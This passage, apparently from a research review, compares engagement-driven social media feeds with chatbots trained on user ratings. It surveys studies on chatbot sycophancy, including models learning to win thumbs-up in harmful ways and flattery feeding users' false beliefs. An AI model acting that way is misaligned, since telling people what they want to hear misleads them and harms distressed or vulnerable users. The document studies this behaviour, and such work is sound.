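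In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. So people's approval at the time can be a poor guide to what they endorse afterward. But the study doesn't show that training on approval caused the problem, and Sharma and colleagues note that people may simply like to defer to someone else's judgment. The problem seemed to become more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons.

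*Position* (2026), a paper calling for chatbots that serve people's well-being, argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval, because a model can learn to endorse a distressed person's beliefs when it should only offer comfort. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to show that even a perfectly rational user can become convinced of something false by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Warning users helps considerably but doesn't fully protect them. A warned user soon stops trusting a chatbot that nearly always agrees, but may keep trusting one that agrees a little less often.

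The argument about who is to blame has spread from feeds to chatbots. Some of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) thought that sycophancy was a by-product of training. Others saw it as a deliberate attempt to keep people engaged, and some blamed the users.

### How far does the comparison go?

A company that trains a feed or chatbot on people's immediate reactions can see good results in its tests and miss harm that appears later or affects only a few users. The experiments with chatbots suggest that this can happen without a social network. On social media, networks and creators may still make the harm much worse.

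A thumbs-up is also a deliberate judgment, closer to a survey answer than to a click, yet models still learned to earn it in harmful ways. This counts against the idea that platforms can fix their feeds just by asking people what they like. A chatbot may have more ways to exploit a weakness than a recommender does, because it can write a new reply for each person, while a recommender can only choose among existing posts. Chatbot companies also train their models on other signals, including written principles, which may limit the effect of user ratings.

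There is as little evidence that chatbots change what people want as there is that feeds do. The GPT-4o update mostly made the chatbot tell people what they already wanted to hear, and the formal model of delusions is about beliefs rather than wants. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. Those effects are closer to a change in preferences, but someone who starts taking their problems to a chatbot may want the same reassurance as before and have found an easier way to get it.
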